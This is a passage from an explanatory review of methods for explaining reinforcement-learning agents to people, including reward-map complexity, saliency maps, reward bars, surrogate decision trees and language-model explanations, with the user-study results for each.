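How people receive the information may also matter. In the multiple resource model, a widely used theory of workload that Sanneman and colleagues describe, people have separate pools of mental capacity. The pools differ in how information reaches the person, how the brain encodes it, the stage of processing and the type of response. Two activities interfere more if they draw on the same pool. On this account, someone watching a game should find a spoken explanation less disruptive than a written one of the same length.

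Researchers can also measure workload without questionnaires, by giving people a second task and seeing how much worse they do it, or by recording heart rate, skin responses and eye movements. These measures do not depend on people's opinions, but physiological sensors are more intrusive and hard to use outside a laboratory. Most of the evidence on explanations of reward functions comes from the NASA-TLX questionnaire, so it concerns how hard the work felt.

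### Measuring an explanation in bits

To balance understanding against workload, a designer needs a way to measure how much information an explanation contains. Sanneman and colleagues base such a measure on the information bottleneck, a mathematical method for compressing data while keeping what is useful for predicting something else.

In their experiments, *X* is a detailed feature, such as a particular square on a grid, and *Y* is its reward. The explanation puts the squares into groups, usually by colouring a map, and *Z* is the group to which a square belongs. The method looks for the grouping that does best on this formula:

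$$\text{maximise}\quad I(Y;Z)-\beta\,I(X;Z)$$

The symbol *I* stands for mutual information, the number of bits of information that one quantity provides about another. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The first term, informativeness, measures how much information the group gives about the reward. The second, complexity, measures how much information the group gives about the exact square. The number β sets the penalty on complexity, so a higher β leads to fewer, coarser groups.

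If four squares are equally likely, two worth 0.9 and two worth −0.9, colouring the good squares green and the bad ones red gives 1 bit of information about the reward and has a complexity of 1 bit. Giving each square its own colour would raise the complexity to 2 bits and still give only 1 bit about the reward. With β at 0.5, the two-colour map scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the four-colour map scores 1 − 1 = 0, so the method produces the two-colour map.

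The method must be extended if the rewards all differ. For example, the four squares might be worth 0.9, 0.7, −0.7 and −0.9. The table shows four ways of grouping them and the error that remains if a person predicts that each square is worth its group's average reward.

| Groups | Complexity (bits) | Informativeness (bits) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| all four together | 0 | 0 | 0.65 |
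| 0.9 with 0.7, and −0.7 with −0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 with −0.9, and 0.7 with −0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0.65 |
| each square alone | 2 | 2 | 0 |

With all four squares in one group, the best prediction for each is 0, and the mean squared error is (0.81 + 0.49 + 0.49 + 0.81)/4 = 0.65. Grouping the squares by sign gives predictions of 0.8 and −0.8, which are each off by only 0.1. Pairing 0.9 with −0.9 and 0.7 with −0.7 is just as complex, but each pair averages 0, so the predictions are no better than with one group.

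Informativeness is the same for both pairings, because each narrows four possible rewards down to two. Mutual information takes no account of the fact that confusing 0.9 with 0.7 is a smaller mistake than confusing 0.9 with −0.9. For this reason, Sanneman and colleagues judge their explanations by the mean squared error, which they call reward distortion:

$$D(Z;Y)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\hat{Y}(Z_i)-Y_i\right)^2$$

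*N* is the number of squares, *Y*<sub>i</sub> is the true reward of square *i*, and *Ŷ*(*Z*<sub>i</sub>) is the best prediction of that reward given only the square's group.

In this example, the first bit of complexity reduces the distortion from 0.65 to 0.01, and the second removes only the remaining 0.01. Adding detail can therefore bring sharply diminishing returns, provided the groups are good.

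Languages appear to make a similar compromise, which is one reason to think that this one suits people. "Crimson" narrows down a colour more than "red" does, but a language that has both words is more complex. Sanneman and colleagues cite research which found that systems of words for colours, relatives and other subjects were close to the best possible balance between precision and complexity. Those vocabularies developed over generations, so the findings are only indirect evidence about how someone will cope with an unfamiliar map of an agent's rewards.

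### Coloured maps of a grid

Sanneman and colleagues first tested the account with 51 participants and analyzed data from 45 of them. Participants had to find the most rewarding route between two squares on a 5-by-5 grid. The researchers set the rewards, and the task involved no trained agent. In one version, the Manhattan grid, a single square was worth +1 and rewards fell steadily with the number of horizontal and vertical steps from it. In the other, the random grid, each square had a random value between −1 and +1.

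The explanation was a heat map that divided the squares into one to eight coloured groups. Some maps grouped squares with similar rewards. Others grouped them by column or row, which made the maps similarly complex but much less informative about the reward. This let the researchers vary complexity and distortion separately. There were 15 kinds of map, and each participant saw one map for each grid. Participants then ranked features, planned a route and filled in the NASA-TLX.

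The results include Spearman correlations, which range from −1 to 1 and show how consistently one quantity rises or falls as another rises. They also include mixed-effects models, which fit a line through everyone's answers while allowing for differences between people, such as some reporting a higher workload whatever they see.

| | Feature ranking and distortion | Best demonstration and distortion | Workload and complexity |
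|---|---|---|---|
| Random grid | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Manhattan grid | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |

People scored lower on both measures of reward-function knowledge as distortion rose. They also found complex maps more work, but this correlation was not statistically significant on the Manhattan grid (p = 0.13). All three relationships were significant in a mixed-effects model that combined the two grids (p < 0.001).

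The weak result for the Manhattan grid may have to do with layout. Squares with similar rewards lie next to each other on that grid, so eight groups can form neat bands, while on the random grid eight groups can be scattered across the map. Complexity in bits does not depend on where the squares are. But only a third of the kinds of map grouped squares by reward. The rest grouped them by row or column and looked the same on both grids. With 45 people, the gap between 0.53 and 0.23 could also be due to chance.

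The correlation of −0.97 is unusually strong for answers given by people, and part of it may come from the scoring. By the fitted line, the average feature-ranking score was 0.35 at zero distortion and about 0.17 at a distortion of 0.2. A person who guessed a complete order at random would average at least a third. Scores far below that suggest that many answers left features tied or unranked, as would be natural with a map of only one or two colours, since people cannot use it to rank squares of the same colour. If so, the score partly measures how many distinctions a map contains, and its correlation with distortion is weaker evidence about how people think than it appears.

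The route-planning score is easier to interpret. The fitted line gives about 1.0, a perfect score, at zero distortion and about 0.58 at a distortion of 0.2. However, the task mostly tested how well people could read the heat map, because the map was laid over the same grid where they planned their route.

### The same idea with colours

In the second experiment, rewards depended on colour instead of place. Forty-seven people took part, and the analysis again covered 45. In one version, a colour's reward was the amount of blue in it. In the other, the researchers divided the amounts of blue into eight ranges and gave each range its own value between −1 and 1. Participants saw a chart of colours with a heat map that grouped the colours by reward or, in the poor explanations, by the amount of red. They then planned a route across a different grid to collect the most valuable coloured samples.

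Feature-ranking scores again fell as distortion rose, with correlations of −0.47 for the continuous rewards and −0.40 for the stepped ones. Route-planning scores had no significant relationship with distortion (p = 0.12 in the combined model). Sanneman and colleagues offer two reasons. Some participants found the best route by guessing even when the map gave them no useful information, which left little room for a good map to improve their scores. People also had to transfer the information from one chart to another before they could plan, while on the first grid it was already in place.

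Good and poor maps differed in content in the same kind of way in both experiments, but the experiments differed in how closely the explanation related to the task. If people had trouble transferring the information to the task, a format can teach them what an agent values without helping them use that knowledge.

Workload rose with complexity in the combined model (p < 0.05), but the correlation was not significant for either type of reward alone (0.24, p = 0.06, and 0.18, p = 0.11). For 45 people, these p-values fit a one-sided test, which checks only for an increase. A two-sided test would give roughly 0.11 and 0.24, so the separate results are weaker than they look. The combined model is better evidence because it accounts for differences in how people use the questionnaire.

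The fitted lines also make it possible to compare the effort of using the explanation with the effort of the task itself:

$$\text{grid: workload}=79.80+33.50\times\text{complexity}$$

$$\text{colours: workload}=156.23+39.43\times\text{complexity}$$

Each extra bit raised the workload score by 33.5 points in the grid task and 39.4 points in the colour task. The colour task's score was already 76 points higher before any complexity was added, as much as 2.3 extra bits would add in the grid task. The colour survey also took longer, averaging 28 minutes against 19.5 for the grid. The comparison is rough because different people took part in the two experiments, but it suggests that the nature of the task can affect workload as much as the amount of information in the explanation does.

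### Choosing how much detail to give

Sanneman and colleagues propose that designers set a maximum acceptable workload, find the corresponding complexity, and choose the explanation with the least distortion at that complexity. On the grid, a workload limit of 130 points would allow (130 − 79.80)/33.50, or about 1.5 bits, which is enough for two equal groups but not for four.

The same limit would rule out every explanation in the colour task, where even a map with a single colour has a predicted workload of 156. A designer would therefore have to measure workload again for each new task, and probably for each group of users. The lines also describe averages, and a person with little time or a second task may reach the limit much sooner.

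The relationship between information and workload may not be linear for very simple explanations either. Sanneman and colleagues point out that an explanation may become harder to interpret once it has lost too much detail, so that workload starts to rise again. A Ms. Pac-Man player told only that the agent "values food" may spend more effort wondering about ghosts than one who sees two weights. Some of their maps had a single group, but a linear model cannot detect such a turning point.

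Using the method on a trained agent also requires knowing the rewards that the explanation is supposed to summarise, and the exact calculations may become too slow in large environments. The method may work better for continuous rewards, where similar features have similar rewards. In both experiments, feature-ranking scores followed distortion more closely with continuous rewards than with rewards that changed abruptly, although route-planning scores on the grids did not show this pattern. Rewards in real tasks often change abruptly, as when a ghost turns blue and the best move changes from running away to chasing it.

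Someone also has to decide how much workload is acceptable. Sanneman and colleagues warn that engineers may favour detailed explanations that score well on understanding but that users find too demanding. Letting users set the level of detail would avoid this, although people who choose an easy explanation may not know what it leaves out.

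## Saliency maps and reward bars

Saliency maps and reward bars both explain a single decision. A map highlights parts of the screen without giving a reason, which the bars supply, but the bars don't show where the rewards and dangers are. Researchers have therefore tested the two formats together as well as separately.

### Making a saliency map

One kind of saliency map uses gradients to highlight the pixels where a very slight change in brightness would most change the network's output. This method is fast and mathematically clear, but in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) found the results hard to interpret, partly because such tiny changes may not correspond to anything that could happen in the game.

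They instead blurred the screen patch by patch, a method known as perturbation. In the game Pong, blurring the ball makes the agent less certain of where it is, whereas covering it with a grey square would add edges that look like a new object. The saliency of the patch around pixel (*i*, *j*) is

$$S(i,j)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left\|\pi_u(I)-\pi_u(I')\right\|^2$$

*I* is the original screen, *I*′ is the screen with that patch blurred, and π<sub>u</sub> is the list of the network's scores for the possible actions. Suppose left scores 2 and right scores 1. If a blur changes these to 1 and 2, the saliency is ½(1 + 1) = 1. If it changes them to 3 and 0, the saliency is also 1, although the first blur reversed the agent's choice and the second strengthened it. A bright patch can therefore mark a reason for or against the action.

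A saliency map is most useful when the viewer only needs to know where the agent is attending. Greydanus and colleagues trained agents that could earn high rewards by reading hints hidden in pixels at the top of the screen, and report that saliency maps helped non-experts detect this. Seeing that an agent attends to those otherwise meaningless pixels is enough to reveal the problem.

### Making reward bars

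To train an agent with a separate Q-value for each type of reward, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, used a learning rule that updates the estimates after every action:

$$Q_c(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q_c(s,a)+\alpha\left[R_c(s,a)+\gamma\,Q_c(s',a')\right]$$

The letter *c* stands for one type of reward, and *s*′ and *a*′ are the next state and action. The learning rate α sets how far each new experience moves the estimate. It was 0.1, and the discount factor γ was 0.9. Suppose the agent's estimate of the reward from destroying enemy forts is 50 points. It then destroys one for 100 points, and its estimate of further such reward from the next state is 40. The new estimate is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × (100 + 0.9 × 40) = 58.6.

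The update rule for each type of reward uses the same next action, which the agent chooses by the total Q-value. Adding these rules together gives the ordinary rule for the total, so the bars always sum to the value the agent uses to choose its actions. Splitting the Q-value need not make the agent perform worse. Septon and colleagues found that an agent with separate Q-values earned about as much reward in a driving game as an ordinary one.

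The bars are most informative when two actions have similar totals. Suppose Ms. Pac-Man can go left, towards a power pill surrounded by ghosts, or right, along a corridor of ordinary pills:

| Reward type | Left | Right | Left minus right |
|---|---|---|---|
| pills | 6 | 14 | −8 |
| power pills | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| blue ghosts | 24 | 10 | +14 |
| dying | −9 | −4 | −5 |
| **total** | **26** | **24** | **+2** |

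The two plans are very different, even though the totals suggest that the agent has little reason to prefer either. By going left, the agent accepts fewer pills and more danger for the chance to eat ghosts.

*A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* describes two ways to present such a comparison. A reward difference explanation shows the whole last column, while a minimal sufficient explanation shows only the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here the disadvantages add up to 13, so the 14 points from blue ghosts are enough and the extra point from power pills can be left out. The advantages left out must add up to less than the overall margin, which is 2 in this example, so when a decision is close, the minimal explanation may be almost as long as the full one.

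### Testing maps and bars together

Anderson and colleagues tested both formats on 124 students who had never taken an AI course and first reported the results in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*. They built a simple strategy game in which the agent controls a tank. At each of 14 decision points, the tank must attack an object in one of four quarters of the map. The agent gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points when it or its friends take damage.

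The experiment had four groups of about 31 people. Each group saw saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. Participants predicted each attack before they saw what the agent did. Everyone outside the control group then also saw an explanation of the decision, so their predictions tested whether they had learned from the explanations of earlier decisions. At the end, participants described in their own words how the agent worked.

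The researchers scored these descriptions by giving 25 per cent for each of four basic ideas: the agent acts consistently, maximises its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. They gave a little extra credit for finer observations and deducted a few points for misconceptions.

People who saw both formats scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005). The published variance figures imply a gap of about 23 percentage points, a fairly large effect (d of about 0.74). Neither format alone improved scores significantly over the control group.

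Either format may still help on its own, because a medium-sized effect can easily go undetected with groups of 31. Anderson and colleagues tried to separate the two contributions by comparing everyone who saw bars with everyone who did not (p = 0.012), and likewise for maps (p = 0.086). But both comparisons include the people who saw bars and maps together. If only the combination had helped, each comparison would still show half of its advantage, so these results cannot establish that bars or maps work alone.

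The descriptions are better evidence of what people learned from each format. Of the 46 participants who wrote that the agent maximises its score, 36 had seen bars, as had all eight who noticed a fault in the agent's estimates. The agent had sometimes attacked its friends at random during training, and its estimates still included penalties for this after it had stopped. The bars showed these penalties, but only about one in eight of the people who saw bars mentioned the fault.

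Saliency maps seemed to help people notice that the agent became reckless when it was about to die, since 10 of the 15 people who mentioned this had seen maps. This evidence is much weaker, because a split at least that favourable to maps would occur by chance about one time in seven if maps made no difference.

Participants who saw bars, with or without maps, also reported significantly higher mental demand than those who saw only maps (p = 0.007, an effect of about 0.54 on a scale like Cohen's d). Those who saw both felt more hurried than expected from the separate effects of maps and bars. They ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for the other three groups together.

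Part of this burden may come from the design of the screen. The group with maps alone had one row of saliency maps, while the combination group could look at four. Their screen also held 24 reward bars, six for each of the four possible attacks. The experiment therefore shows that a large display of both formats is demanding, but a smaller one might be much less so.

### Easy and hard decisions in the same game

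Combining saliency maps with reward bars helped people describe the agent but did not reliably help them predict its attacks. Each of the four groups was the most accurate at several of the 14 decision points, and no group clearly improved during the session.

| Decision points | Situation or strategy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5, 13 | explanations seemed unnecessary | at least 75 per cent of the control group were right |
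| 6, 9, 11 | a simple rule could work, such as attacking the weakest enemy at point 6 | control group most accurate, combination group least accurate |
| 4, 7 | the agent ignored an enemy tank that threatened a friend | accuracy low, but higher with bars |
| 10, 12 | the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies | no group did better than guessing |

At point 6, a member of the control group correctly chose the enemy with the lowest health. A participant who saw both formats tried to weigh the tank's own health, the difference between friends and enemies, and a supposed preference for healthy targets, and got it wrong. This fits the idea that too much information led people away from a simple answer. However, luck could explain why the control group came first and the combination group last at points 6, 9 and 11. If the explanations had no effect, this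 would still happen at three or more of the 14 points about one time in ten.

The decisions about enemy tanks show a more specific benefit of the bars. Most people expected the agent to defend its friend, and 77 per cent were wrong at point 4. None of the six reward types covers damage to enemy tanks, so people who saw the bars had a clue that the agent gained little by attacking one. About two thirds of those who predicted correctly at point 4 had seen bars.

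Bars could also distract people from the game. Participants who saw only bars often tried to imagine what the next set of bars would look like. On average, they mentioned the current state of the game in 9.1 of their 14 predictions, compared with 11.6 in the control group. All of them predicted wrongly at point 10. Anderson and colleagues suggest that these participants needed the maps to see how much weight the agent gave to its own health.

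Accuracy ranged from almost perfect to no better than guessing, even though the rules, the number of reward types and the four-part map stayed the same throughout. The whole-task axes of complexity therefore miss an important source of difficulty, which is how far a particular decision departs from what people would do themselves. Averaging accuracy over all 14 decisions would hide both the benefit of bars at point 4 and the possible harm of the combination at point 6. Anderson and colleagues recommend giving explanations on demand, since people do not need help with every decision.

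### Stories that saliency maps do not test

A viewer may explain a highlight in a way that is plausible but wrong. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims about agents that researchers had made from saliency maps in 11 papers. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some were hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

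Atrey and colleagues then tested three such stories by changing the game. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks, and a tunnel through the wall lets the ball bounce behind it. Saliency maps often highlight the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at it. If so, the highlight should follow the tunnel when the whole wall moves sideways. Instead, the highlight weakened when the wall moved left and strengthened when the wall moved right, so it depended on the tunnel's location as well as its presence.

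The other two tests used Amidar, a maze game like Pac-Man. The maps highlighted the score on the screen, which suggested that the agent used it as a guide. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down, reset it repeatedly or replaced it with random numbers. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, but the highlighting on the score stayed much the same. The maps correctly showed that the score mattered, but showed almost nothing about how it affected the agent.

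In the last test, measurements over 1,000 frames showed no substantial relationship between enemies' distance and their saliency, and moving the enemies closer had almost no effect on saliency. People watching the videos had thought that enemies became more salient as they approached, which would have suggested that the agent had learned to watch for nearby threats.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses, which researchers must then test by changing the game. Their experiments cover only two games and involve no study participants. But if researchers who know how the maps work can draw false conclusions from them, non-experts probably can too.

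### Better maps and better tests

One reply is that the maps themselves need improvement. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, argue that earlier methods highlight too much. In chess, for example, removing a player's queen makes every move look worse, so the queen lights up even if it has nothing to do with the chosen move. Their method, SARFA, gives a piece a high score only if removing it specifically weakens the chosen move:

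$$S=\frac{2K\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

Δ*p* is how much value the chosen move loses relative to the alternatives when the piece is removed. *K* is close to 1 if the other moves keep their values relative to one another and falls towards 0 if those relative values change a lot. With Δ*p* at 0.4, a piece scores 0.57 if *K* is 1 but only 0.27 if *K* is 0.2.

Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 experienced players. The players solved 57 per cent of the puzzles without a map and 72 per cent with SARFA maps. They solved 41 per cent with maps made by Greydanus and colleagues' method and 25 per cent with maps made by a third method, so a poor map may be worse than none. However, a map that highlights the pieces involved in the winning move is a hint, so the experiment measures help with chess more than understanding of the program. When Towers and colleagues used SARFA maps in their 2025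 study, people identified the agent's goal at close to chance.

Another reply is to check by computer whether a map reflects the agent. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) warn in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that user studies alone may measure only how convincing a map looks. One of their tests replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, which should change a faithful map a great deal. Another starts with the screen fully obscured and uncovers the pixels the map marks as most salient first, about 1.2 per cent of the screen at a time. If the map is right, the agent's preference for its original action should return quickly.

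The tests revealed a weakness in the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues. Its maps depended less on the network's final layer than those of a very similar method. Such tests can rule out maps that misrepresent the agent, but a person can still draw the wrong conclusion from a faithful map, as the Amidar score illustrates.

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that researchers still typically make maps for one agent in a few states and interpret them by eye, which is the problem that Atrey and colleagues raised. The paper proposes measuring an agent's attention systematically instead, which would help researchers more directly than it would help non-experts.

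### Reward bars with summaries and videos

Septon and colleagues chose reward bars because an earlier study had found little benefit from adding saliency maps to video summaries. They ran one experiment with a simulated highway (127 participants) and one with Ms. Pac-Man (159 participants). Some participants saw moments when the agent's choice mattered most, and others saw random moments from its play. Half of each group also saw reward bars. All participants then judged which of two rewards each agent valued more, or whether it valued them equally.

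Bars improved these judgements in both games, with p-values between 0.014 and 0.018 for the highway game and below 0.001 for Ms. Pac-Man. Showing people important moments helped only in Ms. Pac-Man, and only among people without bars (p = 0.002). For people with bars, the choice of moments made no significant overall difference.

Septon and colleagues suggest that showing people an agent's important moments still helped when its preferences were close in strength. One highway agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. Among people who saw reward bars, those shown important moments judged this agent correctly 55 per cent of the time and those shown random moments 44 per cent, but the confidence intervals overlap widely. With the Ms. Pac-Man agent that slightly preferred blue ghosts to pills, even the best groups were right about 30 per cent of the time, no better than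 guessing among three answers.

Septon and colleagues acknowledge that their task also favoured bars, because bars come close to showing directly which reward an agent values more. In the tank game, people had to predict a new decision before seeing its bars. This may be why bars helped clearly in Septon and colleagues' study but unevenly in the tank game.

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) combined reward bars with short videos of what would follow from the agent's chosen action and from its second choice. Their participants also judged the preferences of highway agents and could look back at the explanations while answering. Each person saw one explanation format in the first study and all three in the second.

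| Average share of correct answers | First study (115 people) | Second study (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| summary without explanations | 0.31 | not tested |
| outcome videos | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| reward bars | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| videos and bars | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The combination was significantly better than either format alone in both studies (p < 0.001). Participants in the second study always saw the combination last, so practice may have helped, but the first study did not have this problem. The two formats also supply different information, since the bars show what the agent expects to gain and the videos show what the car would do.

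People liked the combination less than you would expect from their scores. In the second study, 53 per cent ranked it last of the three, while 57 per cent ranked the videos first. Amitai and colleagues suspect that mental overload was the reason, although they did not measure workload. Their display was much smaller than the one in the tank game, with bars for only two actions and three types of reward. They propose showing the information in stages and letting people control how much they see at once.

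## Written explanations and decision trees

With saliency maps and reward bars, people have to put the agent's reason into words themselves. A written explanation states the reason, and a decision tree shows the conditions under which the agent takes each action. Many programs that write explanations start from a decision tree, so the two formats often contain the same information.

### Fitting a tree to a trained agent

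To build a tree that imitates an agent, researchers record the action the agent takes in each state as it plays. A program then searches for the yes-or-no question, such as whether a ghost is within three squares, that best separates the actions, and repeats the search within each group. Researchers call the finished tree a surrogate.

A surrogate decision tree that makes a wrong move can end up in a state the agent never reached, where it has no examples to imitate. To supply such examples, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, also run the tree in the environment. They record what the agent would have done in the states the tree reaches, add these examples to the data and fit the tree again.

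The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of states in which the tree and the agent choose the same action. In *Why?*, Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021) reached a fidelity of at least 99 per cent in three small tasks. They had a complete list of the states the tree had to cover, so the tree could memorise the agent's choices.

A tree can earn as much reward as the agent without being faithful to it. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, fitted trees to agents that play the game RoadRunner. One tree slightly outscored its agent but chose the same action in only 54.7 per cent of states. Someone who learned that tree would know a good way to play but would mispredict the agent almost half the time.

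A surrogate that agrees with its agent more often can still earn less reward. In the spacecraft-landing game used for *ReShap*, the decision tree agreed with its agent in 78 per cent of states but earned only 46 per cent of the agent's reward. A surrogate based on weighted sums agreed with the same agent in 73 per cent of states and earned almost twice the agent's reward. For predicting what the agent will do, a surrogate's fidelity (how often it agrees with the agent) matters more than the reward it earns.

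### Why a faithful tree grows with the task

Each test in an ordinary decision tree compares one feature with a threshold, so some simple rules require very large trees. Suppose an agent runs away exactly when the ghost is closer than the power pill, and both distances range from 1 to 8 squares. The tree cannot compare the two distances directly, so it has to test whether the pill is one square away, then whether the ghost is, then whether the pill is two squares away, and so on. An exact tree needs 14 tests, or 30 if the distances go up to 16.

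The sentence "it runs away when the ghost is closer than the power pill" covers both cases. A designer could also reduce the tree to one question by adding a feature that records whether the ghost or the pill is closer, but they would have to know beforehand that this comparison matters.

Extra actions add to the problem because the tree must separate more choices. Qian and Zhao's method looks for a borderline state between each pair of actions. The nine actions in their version of Ms. Pac-Man give 36 pairs, and the 18 in RoadRunner give 153.

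Each extra level of questions can double the number of end points in a decision tree. A tree three questions deep has up to 8 end points, and one ten questions deep has up to 1,024, but the path to a single end point grows only from three questions to ten. In a hard task, a complete tree may therefore be unreadable as a global explanation while a single path is still readable as a local explanation.

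### Three ways to write the text

The simplest method fills in a template with the conditions on a path, for example "The agent turns right because there is a ghost within three squares on the left and no wall on the right." The text is as accurate as the tree, but every condition makes it longer. The program can shorten it by omitting redundant conditions. If a path requires a ghost to be within eight squares and later within three, the program can leave out the first condition.

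Another method trains extra models to track what influenced the agent. In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022), each source of reward has its own "influence predictor", which learns alongside the agent:

$$U_c(s_t,a_t)=\left|r^{c}_{t+1}\right|+\gamma\max_{a'}U_c(s_{t+1},a')$$

*c* stands for one source of reward, such as a staircase the agent might fall down, and *r*<sup>c</sup> is the reward or penalty from that source alone. If the agent loses 1 point for falling and γ is 0.9, the influence of the stairs is 1 for the step that leads onto them, 0.9 for the step before and 0.81 for the one before that.

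When a user asks why the agent did not take another route, the program simulates both routes and averages each influence along each one. It then uses a template to write an explanation, for example that the other route passes close to the stairs and that the agent's own route "feels safer". Unlike reward decomposition, this method does not require the designer to change the agent.

Influence measures how quickly the agent could reach the stairs if it headed straight for them, because the formula ignores the sign of the reward and always takes the maximum. A reward bar instead shows what the agent expects to lose by following its own policy. For an agent that walks safely along the edge of the stairs, the influence would be high and the bar close to zero.

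In the third method, Zhang and colleagues give a large language model a description of the task, a few example explanations, and a written version of the path through the surrogate tree. They include the path to stop the model from guessing. They tested the method in a simulated search-and-rescue task with 20 rooms, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. Some agents cleared rubble as soon as they found it, while others explored every room first.

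In situations that fitted both strategies, GPT-4, a model from 2023, identified the explore-first strategy 90 per cent of the time when it had the path. When it had only a sample of the agent's earlier moves, or no information about the agent's behaviour, it never identified that strategy and instead described the agent as trying to rescue people as soon as possible. Newer models may do better, but any model that fills gaps with sensible behaviour will be least reliable when an agent behaves oddly and people most need an explanation.

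A path also leaves out information that could help predict the agent's next action, because it contains only the conditions for the current one. When a rubble-clearing agent was about to finish a job, GPT-4 predicted its next action correctly 40 per cent of the time from the path-based explanation, compared with 75 per cent from an explanation based on earlier moves.

### One driving policy in four formats

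The best comparison of text and trees is the highway study, which *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024) reports in full. The researchers took the car's policy from a collection of 200 that people had specified. It was a complete tree three levels deep, with seven questions, the largest size in the collection. They derived the plain text, the simplified text and the program from that tree, so all four formats described the policy exactly.

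Participants watched a one-minute video of the car, then predicted its next moves in four short clips, choosing from five options for each clip. They made these predictions before and after seeing an explanation. Tambwekar and Gombolay counted correct answers and also computed a score weighted by confidence. Each correct answer added the person's confidence, from 0.2 to 1, and each wrong answer subtracted it. The score was the total with the explanation minus the total without it, so it could range from −8 to 8.

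Out of four predictions, people with the tree got about 1.3 more right than people with the simplified text, and 1.1 more than people with the plain text. Compared with people who had the simplified text, confidence scores were 2.5 points higher for people with the tree and 1.4 points higher for people with the program. But people rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree (p < 0.05) or the program (p < 0.001).

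The tree probably succeeded in part because readers could follow one branch and ignore the rest, whereas with text they had to search for the relevant sentence. Although some ratings were unfavorable to the tree, people found it and both kinds of text significantly easier to use than the program.

Prediction scores with the simplified text were better relative to those with the tree or the program when participants had less computer-science experience. In usefulness ratings, participants with more experience favored the text over the program by a smaller margin. Only 46 of the 231 participants reported any such experience, so these estimates depend on a small group, and programmers alone are unlikely to account for the tree's overall lead.

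Some participants saw the car crash at the end of the first video, while others saw it reach a finish line. The same policy drove the car in both versions. Those who saw the crash had a less favourable attitude to the agent (p < 0.05), a measure that included how pleasant they thought it would be to use. The crash had no significant effect on usefulness ratings or prediction scores, although the abstract suggests that it affected usefulness.

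### Text that people gave up on

Generated text can become unreadable even in a small task. Mishra and colleagues built PolicyExplainer, a visual interface that draws the conditions on a decision tree's path as a coloured line through the relevant features. They compared it with text generated by Hayes and Shah's 2017 method, which lists all the conditions that answer a question. Both explained the behaviour of a taxi that collects and delivers a passenger on a grid of 25 squares.

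Ten computer science graduate students with little or no experience of reinforcement learning used both interfaces. They read answers to questions about why the taxi took an action, why it did not take another, and when it takes a given action. Participants gave up in several trials with the text, and one said the explanations "made no sense so I gave up".

| Question | Visual interface (seconds) | Text, completed trials only (seconds) |
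|---|---|---|
| why this action? | 39.7 | 97.8 |
| why not another action? | 58.5 | 86.9 |
| when does it take this action? | 56.2 | 55.8 |

The times for text are probably too low, since they leave out the trials people abandoned. The visual interface did even better in the ratings. On a seven-point scale for how easy the explanations were to understand, its lowest rating was higher than the highest rating for the text.

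However, this study was very small, and participants told the experimenter when they thought they understood the taxi, but were not tested on it. The visual interface also showed less at once. Its answer to a "when" question gave only the three most common sets of conditions, and users could look at other panels with pictures of the states. A short text with the same three sets of conditions might have done much better, so the study is stronger evidence against exhaustive lists than against text.

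### Text compared with heat maps and Q-values

Alabdulkarim and colleagues compared their influence-based text with two other formats and a control group. Their 81 participants watched an agent that had to reach a green square in a small grid world while avoiding dangerous objects. Nobody told them which coloured shapes were dangerous. Three times, they predicted whether the agent would go up or down, then saw the answer and an explanation. After the first prediction, the researchers chose which shapes were dangerous so that everybody got it wrong, and they kept the same shapes dangerous for the other two predictions.

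| Explanation | Both later predictions right | Found the explanation useful |
|---|---|---|
| influence-based text | 86% | 81% |
| average Q-value of each route | 67% | 48% |
| heat map of the agent's values | 63% | 32% |
| none | 55% | not applicable |

Unlike the highway study, this study tested learning, because people made each prediction before they saw its explanation. The group given text explanations did best, but only its lead over the group given no explanation was statistically significant. Even that result is fragile, with about 20 people in each group. A single test across all four groups, calculated from the published percentages, gives a p-value of about 0.19.

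The text also had an advantage in content because it named the dangerous objects, which was what people needed to learn, while a typical Q-value explanation showed only that one route averaged 9.84 and the other 9.66. When participants gave reasons for their predictions, 71 per cent of the text group used the kind of information their explanation had provided, compared with 28 per cent for Q-values and 21 per cent for heat maps. A heat map with the dangerous objects labelled might have closed much of the gap.

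### Testing a language model's explanations on people

Zhang and colleagues showed 29 university students clips of the search-and-rescue agents. The students predicted an agent's next action, read an explanation, and predicted the action again. The explanation came from the language model given the tree path, the language model given a sample of earlier moves, a template that put the path into words, or a human expert.

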